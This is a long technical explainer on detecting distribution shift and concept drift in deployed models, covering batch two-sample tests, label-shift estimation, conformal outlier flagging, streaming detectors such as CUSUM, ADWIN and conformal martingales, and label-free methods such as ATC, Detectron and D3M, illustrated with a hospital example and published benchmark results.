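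A classifier that is right on 50.2% of a million held-out images is 4 standard errors above chance, because the standard error is only 0.05 percentage points. This is stronger evidence of a change than 550 right answers in 1,000, but the change may be much smaller. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses held-out accuracy to measure the size of a shift as well as to test for one. Doubling the accuracy's excess over one half gives the minimum share of probability by which the two distributions differ, which is 10% for the 1,000 answers and 0.4% for the million images.

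An accuracy of 50.2% could arise if 0.4% of the new X-rays carried a distinctive mark and the classifier identified only those images as new. It would then be right on all the old images and 0.4% of the new ones. The change would be trivial if the mark were a technician's new label in the corner, but important if it were the shadow of an unknown lung disease, so the p-value and the size of the shift are not enough to decide whether anyone should act. Finding out whether the model has become less accurate requires other methods.

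Rabanser and colleagues detected a real shift between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers usually treat as randomly split. Many of the most distinctive images were sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference is hard to see, and they found it harmless when they checked.

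One remedy is to test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance, instead of whether there is any difference at all. Suppose the hospital decides to ignore any shift that leaves the classifier below 52% accuracy. At the 5% level, the test still raises an alarm for 550 right answers in 1,000, but not for 502,000 in a million. A hospital that repeats any of these tests every week must also allow for the false alarms that accumulate over time.

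### How the tests compare

*Failing Loudly* was an early broad comparison of these tests on images. Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of shift to test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotation, alterations meant to fool a classifier, and the removal of one class. They varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100% and the number of new images from 10 to 10,000, and repeated each experiment on five random splits. The table shows how often four of the tests detected a shift at the 5% level.

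| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on a classifier's probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Classifier for old and new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The simple tests on a classifier's probabilities did best overall, which surprised the researchers, but their results varied widely between shifts. They detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images, but always detected the shift in batches of 20 images that contained only zeros, some of them rotated or moved.

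Koch and colleagues ranked the tests in nearly the opposite order on medical images. With 100 retinal photographs, the classifier trained to tell old data from new detected a shift to low-quality images almost every time, while MMD with a trained kernel detected it 22% of the time. KS tests on the diagnostic model's outputs were also much weaker than the classifier, and failed completely when the new batch contained only women. The diagnosis presumably depends little on a patient's sex, so the outputs hardly change.

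Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers counted images. Rabanser and colleagues split each new sample in half, so with ten new images the classifier trained on only five. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on a separate, much larger collection of old and new photographs and counted only the images used in the final test. When they cut that collection to 1% of its size, the classifier's power at 100 test images fell to 0.72, still far above 0.14 for MMD and 0.03 for the KS tests. A hospital could train a classifier this way with months of images from a new scanner, but not with only the first ten.

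The ranking of the tests also depends on the kind of change. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared tests on artificial data with 250 points in each sample. MMD was among the best when the average had moved, but a new nearest-neighbour test did best when only the spread had changed.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, first reproduced three of the *Failing Loudly* tests, with average errors of 0.03 to 0.05 in the detection rates. They then took a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and gave each row an artificial yes-or-no label, changing the rule for assigning it partway through. They compared 50 successive batches with a fixed reference sample. The tests used the label and about ten other columns, so the results don't show how well the tests detect a change in the inputs alone.

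KS tests raised an alarm on every batch, whether or not it had changed, because two columns held identification numbers whose distribution always differed between the reference sample and the batches. That difference was about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 for the real change in the label. The samples did differ, so the alarms were correct, but they were useless for finding the change in the label.

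A fast version of MMD gave the best results. It turns each row into 200 random features whose products approximate the kernel. The test then needs only the average feature vector of each sample, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using 29 batches from before the change, which allows for ordinary variation between batches. When the change was strong, the test flagged 80% of the changed batches and 3% of the unchanged ones. When the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, it flagged none of the changed batches. These figures come from one run per scenario, and some of the batches used to set the threshold were also used to calculate the false alarm rate.

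### Estimating how common each diagnosis has become

If the hospital has reason to believe that only the frequencies of the diagnoses have changed, it can estimate the new frequencies without new labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed a method called *black-box shift estimation*, and later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. Under label shift, the images belonging to each diagnosis look the same as before, so the model's error rates for each diagnosis also stay the same. If ŷ is the predicted and y the true diagnosis, then

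q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j)

The hospital can count the model's predictions on recent X-rays to get the left side of the equation, and measure the error rates on old labelled X-rays. There is one equation per diagnosis, and the only unknowns are the new frequencies q(y = j).

Suppose the model only decides whether a patient has pneumonia. It detects 90% of cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of other patients (its specificity). If it now calls 26% of patients positive and the true rate is π, then

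0.26 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

and π is 0.16/0.8, or 20%. The rate of positive predictions is 6 points higher than the true rate because 8% of all patients are false positives, while the model misses another 2% who do have pneumonia. If the old rate was 10%, the hospital can retrain the model with each old pneumonia case counting twice and every other case counting 0.89 times.

The model needn't be accurate, but a less accurate one makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 recent patients, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points if the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and about 15 points if both are 60%. If both are 50%, the model's predictions are unrelated to the disease and the equations have no unique solution. The training data must also contain every diagnosis that now occurs, so the method doesn't work when a new disease appears.

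The most important assumption is label shift. If a new scanner lowered the specificity from 90% to 81% while pneumonia stayed at 10%, the model would also call 26% of patients positive, and the formula would wrongly indicate that pneumonia had doubled. When the assumptions hold, the frequencies of the diagnoses have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predictions have. That gives a theoretical reason to test a model's outputs, though Rabanser and colleagues found that such tests also detect many other shifts.

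### Flagging individual images with conformal p-values

An alarm for a batch doesn't identify the X-rays responsible. *Conformal p-values*, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, applied to this problem, turn any novelty score into a test of each image. The hospital scores n familiar images that it kept out of training, called the calibration set. For a new image it computes

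p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

When four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new image is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the probability of a p-value of 0.005 or less is at most 0.005. This bound holds for any score, but a bad score will give novel images ordinary p-values too.

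Flagging every image with a p-value below 0.05 would still bury a few novel X-rays under false alarms. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the **false discovery rate**, the average share of flagged images that are really familiar. It sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk/m

and flags the k images with the smallest values. Here α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The threshold relaxes when many images look novel, because a few false alarms then make up a smaller share of the total.

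Suppose a batch of 1,000 X-rays contains five cases of the new disease, all scoring above every calibration image, and the limit is 10%. With 999 calibration images, each of the five cases has a p-value of 0.001. The procedure can flag five images only if their p-values are 0.0005 or less, so it would usually flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration images, the five p-values drop to 0.0001, and the procedure flags all five cases. Detecting rare novelties therefore requires a large calibration set, even if the score is perfect.

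*On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) points out that the p-values in a batch depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few high scores, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the share of false flags within its limit on average over possible calibration sets, and they offer a stricter version for the particular set the hospital has. A limit on the average also allows some batches to have a much higher share of false flags, so *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) seeks to bound the share itself.

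Some cases are unusual only in context, such as a blood value that is common in adults but not in children. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more weight to calibration examples from a similar context and also use the new batch to learn what is normal there. They tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, adding artificial anomalies to 10% of the data and setting the limit on false discoveries at 20%. With one of their two scores, the method found 57% of the anomalies, compared with 26% for ordinary conformal p-values. About 15% of the flags were false with either method. An earlier method that also used context found 39% of the anomalies, but 24% of its flags were false, which is above the limit.

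These guarantees all require the familiar images in the new batch to be *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information. A new scanner breaks this condition. If it raises the novelty score of every X-ray, X-rays of ordinary pneumonia will get small p-values, and the share of false flags can far exceed the limit until the hospital collects a new calibration set.

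## Detecting change in a stream as it arrives

A batch test is designed to be used once, but the hospital uses its model on new patients every day, and nobody knows when a change will come. If staff test each day's patients at a false alarm rate of 5% and nothing changes, the probability of n days without an alarm is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half after 14 days and is practically zero after a year. Repeating the test on all the data so far doesn't help, because the p-value fluctuates as data accumulate and, with enough repetitions, will fall below 0.05 by chance.

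A monitor that never stops therefore needs a different measure of false alarms, usually the average number of observations until one occurs. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for common detectors this number roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the average is enough to estimate the chance of a false alarm over any period. If the average is 10,000 patients, the chance of a false alarm among any 1,000 patients before a change is about 10%. The designer fixes this average and looks for the detector that detects real changes with the shortest delay. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces this trade-off between false alarms and delay back to the statisticians Shewhart and Wald.

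### CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* algorithm, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence for a change. Let p₀ be the distribution of an observation x before the change and p₁ the distribution afterwards. Each observation contributes the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ = log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)]

which is positive if x fits the new distribution better. If the change came at observation k, the evidence for it at observation n is the sum of ℓ from k to n. Since k is unknown, CUSUM uses the value of k that gives the largest sum. It doesn't have to try them all, because the best starting point either stays the same when a new observation arrives or, if the sum has become negative, moves to the next observation. This gives

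Λₙ = max(0, Λₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with Λ₀ = 0

and an alarm when Λₙ reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a blood value, on a standardised scale, follows a bell curve with variance 1, and its mean may rise from 0 to 1. Then ℓ = x − ½. If Λ starts at 0 and the next five patients have values of 0.3, 1.9, −0.8, 1.6 and 2.1, Λ becomes 0, 1.4, 0.1, 1.2 and then 2.8. Without the reset at zero, the sum would be near −500 after 1,000 ordinary patients, and it would take about 1,000 more patients after the change to return to zero.

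The expected delay follows from the average size of ℓ. Before the change the average is negative, so Λ stays near zero. Afterwards the average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = average of log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] when x follows p₁

and Λ needs about h/D observations to reach the threshold. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ. To get an average of at least γ, the hospital can therefore set h = log γ, and

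delay ≈ log γ / D

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the same formula with an error of a roughly constant number of observations.

For a bell curve with variance 1 whose mean moves by δ, D is δ²/2. If the hospital accepts one false alarm per 10,000 patients, log γ is 9.21. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 9.21/0.5, or 18, patients, and detecting a shift half that size takes about 9.21/0.125, or 74. Reducing false alarms tenfold, to one per 100,000 patients, adds only about five patients to the delay for the larger shift.

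The same formula applies to yes-or-no data. If pneumonia rises from 10% to 20% of patients, each patient confirmed to have it adds log 2, or 0.69, and each patient without it subtracts 0.12. D is about 0.044, so detection takes about 207 patients with confirmed diagnoses, whether or not they have pneumonia.

No detector with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter delay than CUSUM, if delay means the average for the worst possible change point and the worst preceding data. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits the proof to Moustakides in 1986. The result requires the designer to know the distributions before and after the change, and the second is usually a guess. If the hospital designs CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is a quarter of that, ℓ still averages −0.25 after the change.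 Λ then reaches 9.21 only through a run of high values, after about 1,400 patients by a standard approximation. A CUSUM designed for the smaller shift would need about 295.

### Tracking the time since the last change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible *run length* r, the number of observations since the last change point, without choosing a single distribution for the data after a change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability of a drop is the *hazard* H, which is 1/250 if changes come every 250 observations on average and are equally likely at any step.

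When a new observation arrives, the algorithm calculates how probable it was under each run length, using only the data from that run. Call this probability (or density) π_r. If w_r is the previous weight of run length r, the new weights are

w_r · π_r · (1 − H) for a run that grows to r + 1

Σ_r w_r · π_r · H for a run that drops to zero

Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

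Suppose the blood value has had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for a long time, and that after a change its mean would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Before the next patient's value arrives, the probability that a new run has just begun is 1/250, or 0.4%. The value is 4, which has a density of 0.00013 under the old run and 0.058 under a new one, so the probability of a new run rises to about 63%. A second value of 4 reduces the probability that the old run is continuing to less than 0.1%.

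With a constant hazard H, the algorithm always assigns probability H to a run length of zero, whatever the latest observation, because a change at that point affects only later observations. An alarm should therefore depend on the total probability of short runs.

The method estimates when the change happened and predicts the next value, while CUSUM's threshold rule does neither fully. But the designer has to specify how often changes occur and what the data may look like after one, and the method doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate. Its memory and computation per observation also grow with the length of the stream, unless the software drops run lengths with negligible probability. Adams and MacKay tried it on measurements from a borehole, stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the borehole data, the run length dropped where the average visibly jumped.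 They didn't measure false alarms or delay in these demonstrations.

### DDM and ADWIN

Machine learning researchers often monitor a model's errors instead of modelling the data. The *Drift Detection Method*, DDM, keeps the error rate p over all n observations so far and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It remembers the values at which p + s was lowest and, in its usual form, raises an alarm when

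p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

DDM needs the correct answer for every observation, and it responds only to a rise in errors.

Because p is an average over the whole history, DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period. Suppose the hospital's model has made errors on 10% of 1,000 patients and the rate then doubles. If errors arrive at exactly the expected rates, DDM raises the alarm after about 240 more patients. If the stable period had covered 10,000 patients, the alarm would take about 640 more.

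*Adaptive windowing*, or ADWIN, discards old data when they no longer match the new. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from guessing how fast their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and considers every way of cutting it into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. In the basic version, for values between 0 and 1, it drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

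ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ limits the false alarm rate. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. If the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% after 10,000 patients and δ is 0.002, this version needs about 920 more patients to detect the change. The delay is long partly because the method assumes nothing about either error rate and has to allow for many possible places to cut the window. A tighter bound that uses the variance shortens the delay, and compressing the window saves memory.

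According to the documentation of scikit-multiflow's `skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN`, ADWIN accepts any numerical value, so whether it needs labels depends on what the hospital feeds it. It needs labels to monitor errors, but not to monitor blood values or the model's top probability. The same is true of CUSUM and the Bayesian method.

### Betting that something has changed

A *conformal test martingale* is the running wealth of a hypothetical bettor who starts with 1 and bets on the conformal p-value of each new observation. The p-value measures how extreme the observation's score is compared with earlier scores. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no strategy can make money on average. A large profit is therefore evidence of a change.

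Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1

With ε = −1, the bettor expects small p-values. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The multiplier averages exactly 1 over all p-values. If a new scanner produces p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the wealth grows by about 29% per image and reaches 100 after about 18 images.

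*Ville's inequality* guarantees that, if nothing changes, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. If the hospital sets its alarm at 100, it can check after every patient for as long as it likes, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

This strict guarantee can slow detection. A bettor who always chose ε = −1 would lose about 4% of their wealth per image in a typical quiet period, and after 1,000 images would need roughly 175 extra images to recover the losses. Prinster and colleagues spread the wealth over several bets. They also offer the *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure, which adds up the profits from every starting point but, like CUSUM, guarantees only an average time to a false alarm.

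An ordinary martingale raises an alarm for any change, including a harmless one. WATCH, a weighted version of the method, gives more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common among new patients. If the hospital begins to admit more young adults, the scores of earlier young adults count for more. The weighted martingale then tends to grow only if P(y|x) has changed or the weights are wrong. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. An alarm from only the weighted martingale suggests concept drift, while alarms from both suggest a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. The weighted martingale needs labels because it scores the model's prediction errors.

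On a survey of medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 observations, which did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm on average, and the weighted one did not. Both detected harmful concept drift about equally fast on three datasets, with average delays of 115 to 192 observations. An earlier method that tracked how often the true value fell outside the prediction interval took 475 to 813 observations, with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

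The guarantee for WATCH assumes the weights are correct, but the software has to estimate them as data arrive. The original theorem was also wrong, and a corrected version adds the assumption that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their experiments. The diagnosis can also be misleading. If the hospital's new drug changes both the prescriptions in the records and the risk of death, both martingales may raise an alarm, and the rule would attribute the change to the inputs.

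### Why gradual drift is harder

In the examples so far, everything changes at once. In *gradual* drift, a growing share of observations comes from a new process while the rest still come from the old one. In *incremental* drift, a single process changes continuously. Early evidence is weak in both cases because, for small shifts, the evidence per observation grows with the square of the shift. If an average rises steadily to its new level, the first half of the rise provides only about one eighth of the evidence from the whole rise.

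A sliding reference window can miss such a change altogether because the reference moves with the data. Suppose the mean blood value rises by 0.001 standard deviations with each patient, and the hospital always compares the latest 100 patients with the 100 before them. The expected difference between the two means is 0.1 standard deviations, which is only 0.7 times its standard error of 0.14. If the hospital requires a gap of four standard errors to avoid frequent false alarms, each comparison has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of raising an alarm. That chance is the same after 1,000 patients, when the mean has risen by a full standard deviation.

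Comparing the latest 100 patients with the first 100 would show a gap of about 6.4 standard errors. A fixed reference also suits a fixed model, whose accuracy depends on how much the patients differ from its training data, not from last month's patients. However, a fixed reference will keep raising alarms about any lasting difference, even a harmless one.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the problem affects any choice of window. In their example, the mean of a stream climbs from 0 to 10. If a detector cuts the stream in the middle, the two halves have means of roughly 2.5 and 7.5, so it measures about half of the real change. If it cuts near one end, it estimates the mean at that end well and at the other end badly. They conclude that an alarm shows only that two windows differ, and that users can seldom verify what happened in the underlying process.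 This is fair for the timing and size of a drift, but a significant difference between two windows is still evidence that the process changed.

ADWIN is less vulnerable than a fixed-length sliding window because it tries many cuts. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that if the mean moves by at most b per observation, any two means within ADWIN's window probably differ by at most about

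3bN + c/√N

for every N up to the length of the window, where c includes slowly growing logarithms. The best N makes this limit proportional to the cube root of b, so a drift eight times slower only halves the difference that can stay hidden. After each cut, though, ADWIN compares new data with recent data again. It may report a series of small changes without showing how far the stream has moved from the training data.

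### How the detectors compare

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, inserted one artificial change at a random point and repeated this 50 times. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six. The table shows results for a form of concept drift that relabels one class as another. Recall is the share of changes detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

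| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| DDM | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| ADWIN | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| SEED | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| STEPD | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| GMA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED compares short-term with long-term statistics, and STEPD compares recent accuracy with overall accuracy. These two detectors gave the best balance, but more than three quarters of their alarms were false under gradual drift. GMA, which uses a moving average, found every change by raising alarms almost constantly. DDM's higher recall for gradual drift is probably also due to frequent alarms. The period in which an alarm counted as correct was also twice as long for gradual changes, which favours detectors that raise alarms often.

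ABCD(X) missed every relabelling because the inputs stayed the same. When the change shuffled the input columns instead, ABCD(X) detected 96% of abrupt changes and 76% of gradual ones. ADWIN, which monitored errors, fell from 55% to 10%.

These tests supplied the correct answer immediately after each prediction. The hospital has to wait thirty days to learn whether a patient survived, so a detector that monitors errors in the hospital's mortality estimates receives each error a month late.

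Results also depend heavily on the model whose errors the detector monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran three detectors on an artificial stream with gradual drift. When DDM monitored naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, it averaged 238,456 observations between false alarms and missed 70% of the changes. When it monitored a decision tree that grows as data arrive, it averaged 1,408 observations between false alarms and missed 40%. DDM ranked best of the three with naive Bayes and worst with the tree on a score that combines false alarms, delay and misses. Cerqueira and colleagues report that the ranking of detectors largely held across five classifiers, but CUSUM's score on a measure combining precision and recall still ranged from 0 to 0.60.

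Iovine and colleagues then compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, and gradual drift was again the hardest to detect. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. To make the comparison fairer, *What Changed?* (2026) tuned detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams. None of the DDM settings tested achieved this, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one standard artificial stream.

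A detector may be unnecessary if the goal is only to keep a model accurate and labels arrive quickly. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared models that reset after an alarm with models that reset or retrained on a schedule, on 11 data streams. On a stream with ten classes, a decision tree with ADWIN was right 44.5% of the time, while a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) retrained regularly on all past data was right 81.3% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the stronger classifier. With naive Bayes, regular resets had a slightly better median rank than resets triggered by DDM or ADWIN, but with a single decision tree, DDM did better than regular resets. Scheduled retraining can keep a model accurate, but it doesn't warn the hospital that its patients or treatments have changed.

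## Telling harmful change from harmless change without labels

Batch tests and stream monitors that compare inputs can show that the hospital's patients have changed, but not whether the model has become worse. The hospital would need correct labels to measure that directly, and these may arrive late or never. Several methods therefore try to estimate the harm from inputs alone or with a few labels.

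### What inputs alone cannot reveal

Suppose the new drug halves the risk of death while the patients stay the same:

Before the drug, 1,000 patients have the input x and 200 of them die.

After the drug, 1,000 patients have the input x and 100 of them die.

A method that receives only inputs gets the same 1,000 copies of x in both cases, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. Its detection rate for this concept drift therefore equals its false alarm rate, however many patients it monitors.

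Even when the inputs do change, the inputs alone don't determine how harmful the change is. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without, and the model diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds the shadow. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, the shadow appears on 18% of X-rays and the model misdiagnoses 10% of patients. Later, the shadow appears on 26% of X-rays. If this is label shift, 20% of patients now have pneumonia and the error rate is still 10%. If it is covariate shift, half of the patients with the shadow still have pneumonia, and the error rate rises to 13.9%. If the hospital tolerates a rise of 2 points in the error rate, the shift is harmless in the first case and harmful in the second, although the X-rays are the same in both.

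*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution and the new inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(y|x) for that data. Every label-free method must therefore assume something about how the new inputs relate to their correct labels.

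Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that the new inputs are of kinds that occurred in the old data. The hospital can then weight each old labelled case by p_new(x)/p_old(x) and recalculate the error rate, which gives the 13.9% above. Label shift is another, and leads to different weights. It usually changes the inputs too, so if the hospital has reason to assume label shift, it can estimate the size of the shift without new labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) therefore goes too far in stating that covariate shift is the only kind that anyone can identify without labels.

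### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A simple way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels is to average the probability it assigns to its top prediction for each input. If the average is 0.83 on new X-rays, the estimated accuracy is 83%. This works only if the probabilities still match how often the predictions are correct after the shift, and Garg and colleagues note that they usually don't.

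*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) estimates a model's error rate on unlabelled data using a single confidence threshold. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 old labelled X-rays that the hospital kept out of training. ATC sets the threshold so that exactly 100 of the 1,000 have a top probability below it. If 170 of 1,000 new X-rays fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 17%. A variant replaces the top probability with the entropy of all the probabilities.

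Some answers below the threshold can be right. If 60 of the 100 are wrong and 40 are right, another 40 errors lie above the threshold. The estimate is still correct because the 40 right answers below the threshold offset the 40 wrong ones above it. On new data, ATC is accurate as long as these two groups remain equal in size. If the model gives confident diagnoses for 50 X-rays of the new disease, ATC misses all 50 errors.

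Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with true accuracy on many image and text datasets. For newly collected or redrawn images of ImageNet's classes, the entropy version was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, while average confidence was off by 6.0. Errors were much larger when the familiar classes contained kinds of object absent from training. The entropy version's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four such datasets. It still did better than the older methods, but an estimate that can be 10 points off is of little use to a hospital with a tolerance of 2.

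### Searching for disagreement

Disagreement between models can also indicate errors. Garg and colleagues tested a method that trains two networks from different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of new images on which they disagree. On the same ImageNet shifts, the estimate was off by 6.2 points. It tends to be too low because the networks, like those in an ensemble, can make the same mistakes.

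*Detectron*, the method of Ginsberg and colleagues, deliberately searches for disagreement. Suppose the hospital has 20 new X-rays. It trains a second classifier to give the correct diagnoses on the old labelled data and to differ from the deployed model on the new images. For each new image, the training loss is

−[1/(N−1)] Σ log p_c, summed over every diagnosis c except the deployed model's

where N is the number of diagnoses and p_c is the second classifier's probability for c. If the deployed model chooses tuberculosis, the loss is lowest when the second classifier gives no probability to tuberculosis and one half to each of the other two diagnoses. Each new image has a weight of 1/21, so that disagreeing on all 20 is worth less than one additional correct answer on the old data.

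The second classifier can disagree with the deployed model on new X-rays and stay correct on old ones only where the old data don't determine the diagnosis. If the new X-rays closely resemble old ones, changing their diagnoses would also make the old diagnoses wrong. Up to four more classifiers are then trained to disagree with the deployed model on the new images where no earlier classifier has. The test statistic is the share of new images on which at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model.

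A flexible classifier will disagree on some familiar images too. The hospital therefore repeats the procedure with 100 batches of 20 familiar X-rays and raises an alarm only if disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of disagreement on the familiar batches.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One involved heart disease records from different hospitals. Another used CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of images that closely resembles CIFAR-10. The third used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. With only ten new cases and a false alarm rate of 5%, Detectron detected the shift in 24% of trials for heart disease, 37% for CIFAR-10.1 and 97% for Camelyon17. The best competing method on each dataset detected it in 15%, 33% and 42% of trials. A version of Detectron that used the entropy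 of the classifiers' average prediction raised the rate for heart disease to 45%.

These results don't show whether Detectron avoids false alarms on harmless shifts, because all three shifts were harmful and the false alarm rate was measured on unchanged data. If training lasts too long, the classifiers learn to disagree on almost every image, so their disagreement no longer distinguishes new images from familiar ones. If the type of model is too simple, the test can miss a harmful shift. Each new batch also requires more training, so the hospital has to keep the original patient data available for as long as it monitors the model.

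### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which samples alternative answers from the deployed model to avoid training new classifiers.

The hospital first trains a network whose last layer produces a bell curve for each logit instead of a single number. To diagnose an X-ray, the model averages the softmax probabilities over many draws from these curves and chooses the diagnosis with the highest average.

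D3M next measures disagreement on familiar data. For each X-ray in a held-out batch, it draws a set of logits, turns them into probabilities with a temperature τ, and samples a diagnosis from them. The *disagreement rate* is the share of X-rays in the batch whose sampled diagnosis differs from the model's own. D3M repeats the sampling 5,000 times and records the highest rate. Doing the same for 1,000 familiar batches shows how high that maximum usually gets.

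After deployment, D3M calculates the maximum in the same way for a batch of new X-rays. It raises an alarm if the result reaches a high quantile of the maxima from familiar data, such as the 90th percentile for an intended false alarm rate of 10%. This step needs neither labels nor the training data.

Suppose τ is 1, each batch has 50 X-rays, and the model's chosen diagnosis has an average probability of 0.9 on every familiar image. A random set of diagnoses will differ from the model's on about 5 of the 50, and the most different of 5,000 sets will typically differ on about 14. This maximum will reach 16 in fewer than one in ten familiar batches. If a new scanner lowers the average probability to 0.8, the maximum rises to about 21, and D3M raises an alarm.

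The example also shows a weakness of D3M. It draws the diagnoses for different images independently, so when τ is 1, the maximum depends only on how confident the model is about each image. In this form, D3M is close to a batch test for lower confidence. It will rarely contradict a confident answer, whereas Detectron can find a classifier that does.

The table compares the detection rates that Nguyen and colleagues report for D3M and for the basic version of Detectron.

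| Shift and method | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1, D3M | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10.1, Detectron | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Camelyon17, D3M | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17, Detectron | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | – | – |

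The comparison favours D3M in several ways. Its intended false alarm rate was 10%, while the Detectron figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rates on these shifts, and counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on unchanged data. A hospital could also discard runs with too many false alarms, using only unchanged data, but it couldn't tune the settings to a shift that hasn't happened yet. Even among the selected runs, the detection rate for 50 heart disease records had a standard deviation of 0.33.

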